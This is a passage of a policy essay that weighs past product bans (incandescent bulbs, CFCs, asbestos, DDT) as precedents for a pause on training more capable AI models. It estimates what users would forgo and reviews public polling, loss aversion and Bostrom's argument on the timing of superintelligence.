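| LED | 9 watts | $1.50 |

At first the main substitute was the compact fluorescent bulb, which easily paid for itself. But many people disliked its light. The bulb was also slow to reach full brightness and often didn't work with a dimmer, and people worried about breaking one because it contained a little mercury. Anyone who disliked the light noticed it every evening, while a saving of $7 or $8 a year was hard to notice on an electricity bill.

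Some Europeans stocked up before the deadlines, and German hardware chains reported a jump in sales of 100-watt bulbs. A German engineer imported incandescent bulbs and sold them as "heatballs", small heaters that he said gave off light only as a by-product, until the authorities stopped him.

In the United States the bulb became a symbol of government interference. In July 2011 a bill to repeal the standards failed in the House of Representatives, where the 233 to 193 vote in favor fell short of the two thirds the procedure required. That December Congress barred the government from spending money to enforce them. Manufacturers mostly complied anyway, because they had already changed what they made.

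In a 2013 experiment by Dena Gromet, Howard Kunreuther and Richard Larrick, American conservatives were less likely to buy a more expensive compact fluorescent bulb if its label mentioned protecting the environment. Even a substitute that works can evidently lose customers because of its political associations.

An LED that could replace a 60-watt bulb cost about $40 in 2011 but only a few dollars by the end of the decade. LEDs lit up at once, contained no mercury and lasted for years. The share of American households using them for most or all of their indoor lighting rose from 4% in 2015 to 47% by 2020.

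The 2007 law also called for a stricter standard of 45 lumens per watt from 2020, which would exclude halogen bulbs as well. The first Trump administration declined to apply it in 2019. The Biden administration brought it back in 2022 and began to enforce it fully in August 2023, with far less protest than in 2011. Trump called for a return to the looser rules in February 2025, but by then shoppers could get better light from a bulb that cost very little to buy or run.

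### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. Spray cans were easy to replace, and the United States had banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. But many other uses had no good substitute on the market yet. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s and stepped it up again when regulation looked likely. Within a few years refrigerators ran on new gases called HFCs, and people could still keep their food cold. Asthma inhalers took longer to redesign, so governments exempted them until substitutes were ready. HFCs strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use too.

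### Did the bans come too late to matter?

A sceptic could argue that governments ban products only after industry has stopped needing them. Asbestos in the United States fits this view best. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989, before the first ban. It kept falling after the court overturned that ban, and by the late 2010s it was usually below 1,000 tonnes a year. Lawsuits by sick workers, which Gelman traces to an earlier Fifth Circuit decision, from 1973, gave companies a strong reason to stop using asbestos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that most consumer products containing chrysotile had disappeared before the 2024 ban.

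The asbestos ban did restrain the chlorine industry, which probably wouldn't have fought for more time if its plants had been about to stop using asbestos anyway.

DDT fits the sceptic's view less well. Its use fell before the 1972 ban partly because government restrictions had already restrained farmers. Demand also outlasted the ban. In 1975 Louisiana asked for almost a fifth as much DDT as the whole country had used in a year just before the ban.

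Restrictions on DDT reduced the amount in people's food and bodies. Figures in EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975) imply that the amount of DDT in Americans' diets fell by 86% between 1970 and 1973. The amount in their body fat fell by about a quarter between 1971 and 1973. Much of the decline probably came from limits that preceded the ban, because 1973 was the ban's first year.

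Bulbs and CFCs are harder still for the sceptic to explain. About three in ten bulbs sold in the United States in 2020 were still incandescent or halogen, so the standard that returned in 2022 took away a product people were still buying. World production of CFCs was close to its peak when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The expectation of a ban helped create the substitutes that made the ban tolerable, as the EPA had predicted for asbestos.

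Even so, the sceptic is right that cotton growers were already turning away from DDT, and carmakers from asbestos, whereas AI companies want to build more powerful models and have spent enormous sums on it. CFCs are therefore the most relevant of these precedents, because governments acted while the industry was still thriving. But governments had to replace only a few gases with well-understood uses.

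### What could replace a more capable model

If a pause prevented companies from training a stronger model, people could turn to an existing model, a specialised tool or another person.

An existing AI model passes every test of a substitute for the jobs it already does. But people would want a stronger model mostly for jobs that existing models do badly, and for those jobs they are poor substitutes. How much users would miss during a pause depends on how many such jobs there are and how long the pause lasts.

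A specialised tool does one job, such as finding tumours in medical images or predicting the shape of a protein. PauseAI would exempt such tools, so hospitals and laboratories could still get some of the most valuable improvements. But nobody will build a specialised tool unless enough people need it. The woman in Michigan who used a chatbot to find the fault in a wine cooler is unlikely to get a model built for wine coolers. General models are useful partly because they can handle thousands of small jobs like that.

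People can do most of these jobs too, and often better. When Zhao and colleagues blocked participants' AI tools, some participants asked people they knew instead. But human help costs more and takes longer to get. A lawyer charges by the hour, and a doctor may have no appointment until next week. Poor people would probably lose more from a pause, because a wealthy person could hire an expert to do what a better model would have done, while a poor person might have to go without.

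Each of these substitutes may also cause harm. Drug-discovery systems, for example, could help someone make a nerve agent. During a pause on training, developers could still get more out of existing models by giving them more computing time for each answer, connecting them to other software or running many copies together. Users would then lose less from the pause, but it would also remove less of the danger. Relying on these substitutes before studying their dangers would be a little like replacing asbestos pipe with PVC before checking how many deaths PVC causes.

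### Where the comparison breaks

Ruckelshaus could review the uses of DDT one at a time because growers already knew which pests it killed on which crops. With an AI model that does not exist yet, regulators would have to guess which jobs it would do, and could not be sure in advance which ones deserved an exemption.

The makers of the banned products could also sell the substitutes. Philips made LEDs as well as incandescent bulbs, and DuPont made HFCs as well as the CFCs they replaced, so a ban on the old product could increase demand for the new one. AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, but they already earn money from those, and investors have put in money expecting better models.

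The biggest difference is that AI's benefits are much harder to separate from its dangers. Engineers could make bulbs that gave light with much less wasted heat, and refrigerants that carried heat away without destroying ozone. But a substitute that could do everything a banned AI model would have done might be just as dangerous.

For AI, the equivalent of an LED would be an equally capable model that its developers could reliably control. Many campaigners would accept such a model but complain that nobody yet knows how to make one.

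## What a pause on new AI models would take from users

Most AI campaigners would leave today's chatbots running. The argument's fourth premise, that restraint would deprive people of benefits they value, therefore depends on which measure a government adopts and which models it covers.

### Four measures

| Measure | What users would lose | When they would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing existing chatbots | Tools they already use | At once |
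| Restricting some uses | Help with certain tasks, or access for certain people | The next time they tried |
| Halting the training of more capable models | Improvements they would otherwise have had | Gradually, if at all |
| Limiting data centres | Speed, generous usage limits or low prices | When demand outgrew the available computers |

Only a complete withdrawal of AI would make American users lose all of the $172 billion a year in benefits that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate. Restrictions on particular uses can be very narrow, like the bans on AI in schools.

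Limits on data centres would probably affect the heaviest users first. PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits* reports that some customers on a $200 monthly Anthropic plan used computing worth $600 to $1,500 at the company's rates for developers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* reports that the customer who sued, Karl Kahn, claimed Anthropic's expensive plans allowed far less use than advertised. If demand kept growing and companies could not build more data centres, they would have to tighten usage limits or raise prices.

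A halt to training might improve service for a while, because companies could use the spare chips to answer users' questions. The effect on prices is harder to predict. Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026 as companies competed for users, but investors might stop paying for cheap plans if they no longer expected better models.

Over time, a proposal to halt new models can also become a proposal to withdraw existing ones. The leading chatbots of 2026 long ago passed the GPT-4 limit in PauseAI's 2024 proposal. If the international agency in that proposal refused to approve them for use, people would lose the tools they have now.

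In June 2026, an order restricting only some users led to all Claude users losing access to two models. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes, so most customers could go back to the models they had used a week or two earlier.

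Claude users, who had lost Fable 5 just after receiving it, got it back on 30 June. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would temporarily be available only to customers approved by the government, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Most ChatGPT users therefore had to wait for a model they had never tried. A pause on new models would feel more like that wait than like the loss of Fable 5, though it would last much longer.

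### Harrison's reply

In a study of what AI campaigners could learn from the European protests against GM crops, Charlie Harrison considered what a pause would take from users. GM food had offered shoppers very little, whereas more than a quarter of the public already used AI every day, so public support for a pause seemed harder to win. Harrison argued, however, that limits on training future models need not remove the ones people already use. Harrison also cited a YouGov poll in which more frequent users of AI tools were more worried about AI, and doubted that a pause would require great personal sacrifice.

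Harrison wrote this in 2023, before the recent growth in AI use. The point about existing tools still holds, provided that governments restrict only models more capable than those tools. But many more people now use AI often, and their views might differ from those of the early enthusiasts.

A newer poll suggests Harrison is still right about them. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. In it, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. Among daily AI users, 78% supported this, and 49% supported it strongly, compared with 36% of all adults. Less frequent users were no more likely to oppose the idea, but more of them were unsure.

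This is good evidence that heavy use and support for a pause can go together, but weaker evidence that using AI makes people want one. Daily users were also more likely than other people to say that a pause could cause major problems. For example, 40% of them said this about an economic downturn, compared with 26% of all adults. They may simply hold stronger opinions about AI in general. The question also combined pausing with slowing and mentioned careful evaluation as a benefit. The five possible problems listed after it did not include having to manage without a better chatbot.

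### An estimate of what users would forgo

The surveys of what people would accept to give up AI allow a rough estimate of what newer models add. The average user wanted $98.00 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, a rise of $26.50. Applied to everyone using AI in March 2026, that comes to:

$26.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $37 billion a year

If better models caused the entire rise in the value users get from AI, a halt in July 2025 would have left them about $37 billion a year worse off by March 2026 than they actually were. That is roughly a fifth of the $172 billion they would lose if all AI tools disappeared. The median monthly value rose by only about $8, so a typical user would have missed out on less than $100 a year.

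Users would lose more from a longer halt if valuations kept rising. At the same pace, the average user would be missing $79.50 a month after two years, or $110 billion a year for all users together. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026. If that continued, users would lose nothing from a halt by this measure. Neither period is long enough to establish a trend.

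Better models probably explain part of the rise up to March, as the researchers suggest, but people's habits changed too. Someone who learned during those months to use a chatbot for tax forms would value it more even if the model had stayed the same. A pause would not take away this part of the rise, because people could keep learning new uses for the models they already had.

The slight fall after March is another reason for doubt, because companies were still improving their models. But late adopters may have lowered the average, and some models may have come out too close to the July survey for people to get used to them.

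If quality mattered a lot, people who used the best chatbot should also have wanted more money to give up AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude wanted. But this comparison could easily miss an effect of quality, because the average respondent used 2.6 AI products, and rival chatbots released in the same year are more like each other than like their own predecessors from two years earlier.

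These problems mostly suggest that newer models added less than $37 billion a year over those eight months. The next few years could be different. A model that could reliably do someone's accounts or manage a chronic illness might be worth far more to them than anything chatbots did in 2025, and researchers can't survey people about giving up a product they have never used.

### Loss aversion

People usually mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a mug and asked the lowest price they would sell it for. They asked other students, who had no mug, the least money they would take instead of one. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, but the median owner wanted $7.12 and the median student without a mug only $3.12.

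The $37 billion estimate comes from asking people about losing tools they already had. If the ratio from the mug experiments applied to AI, missing out on new models would feel less than half as bad as losing existing ones, equivalent to about $16 billion a year. That figure is only an illustration, because the ratio varies from product to product and researchers dispute how general loss aversion is.

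The same three researchers also studied resentment, which matters more to a campaign than prices do. In telephone surveys, they described a dealer with a shortage of a popular car. 71% of respondents called it unfair for the dealer to charge $200 more than the list price, but only 42% called it unfair to withdraw a $200 discount and charge the list price. Buyers paid $200 more in both cases, but many saw the end of a discount as missing out on a bargain.

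People also rarely organise to defend a benefit they have never had. Many of the people a better model would help in 2029 don't yet know what they will need it for, so they have little reason to write to a politician now. Nuclear campaigners similarly had more success blocking new reactors than closing existing ones.

However, people can come to expect improvement. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people judge losses against what they expected to have, which may be more than they have today. After several years of upgrades, a subscriber may feel that the company owes them next year's model.

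The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 argued that an agreement to slow down would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026), although nobody had taken away anything they were already using. They objected to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing its own progress for safety (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

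Timing therefore matters for campaigners, because a pause would disappoint fewer people if it began before a company announced its next model than if it began after millions had seen a demonstration.

### Changing the question

Support for a pause hardly changed when YouGov tried several wordings in April 2023, ranging from 58% to 61%. In the summer of 2025, 67% of Americans supported a temporary pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on systems that could outperform humans at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

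What changes the answer is the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. The survey set the ban against two different policies:

| Choice offered | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
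| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the same ban was 42 points lower when people could choose safety standards instead. The standards were meant to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from escaping human control, so they promised much of the ban's benefit without its drawbacks. Similarly, a ban on local data centres won 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

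The share who would accept a halt may be higher than 21%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. Many voters evidently want safety first and would accept a halt if they thought nothing milder would work. Campaigners would have to convince them of that, while companies would have a strong incentive to offer standards instead.

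Pollsters have also mentioned drawbacks, though not ones that users would feel. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in February 2026 that voters still favoured rules on AI even if they might slow development or end America's lead.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a more careful test in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, who would enforce the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too small in China to rule out chance.

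However, "innovation" is an abstract thing to give up, and the proposals covered workplaces, policing and warfare rather than chatbots at home. None of these surveys told people that they might have to keep the same chatbot for several years, or checked whether people who heard "pause" or "ban" expected to lose the one they had. Opponents of a pause would have good reason to encourage that misunderstanding, much as Reagan treated the mutual nuclear freeze as unilateral.

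### Medicine that arrives later

Slower medical progress could be a much bigger loss than a weaker chatbot. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. If anything like that is possible, some people who could have lived would die during a pause.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with ageing cured they would have about 1,400. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

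(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would allow a risk of no more than 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas a pause delays the launch. Waiting may make the launch safer, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. When Bostrom accounts for this trade-off, the best delay is often months or a few years, and in many versions it comes after developers have built the system but before they release it widely. AI campaigners want to stop much earlier. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

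The daily death toll overstates the harm a pause would do. About 62 million people die each year, but the harm from a year's delay includes only the lives that AI would have saved. If AI eventually prevented 1% of deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 620,000 additional deaths, which is still a terrible number. Bostrom expects systems just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and must then reach patients worldwide. Specialised medical AI, which PauseAI would exempt, could also deliver some of the advances during a pause.

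In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, even though extinction would also prevent all future generations. Bostrom chose that limit deliberately, and he declined to endorse it as the right view overall in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Häggström also argues that most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

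Polls give Häggström some support. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Yet by Bostrom's reasoning, old people should be the most eager to hurry, since they have the least time to wait. The older voters may not have been thinking about cures for ageing, or may not believe in them.

Some economists reach almost the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that an imaginary planner acting for everyone's welfare would pay at least 70% of each year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even on the assumptions most favourable to building the technology. By comparison, $37 billion is about 0.2% of what American households spend in a year. Such a planner would pay that much for a pause that cut the risk of extinction by even a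 few hundredths of a percentage point.

The $37 billion leaves out delayed medicine, which could make the total loss far larger. But whether either loss is worth accepting depends on how much safer AI would become during a pause. Even a large loss could be worthwhile if safety researchers used the time well, but if developers learned nothing, users and patients would have given up the benefits for no gain in safety.
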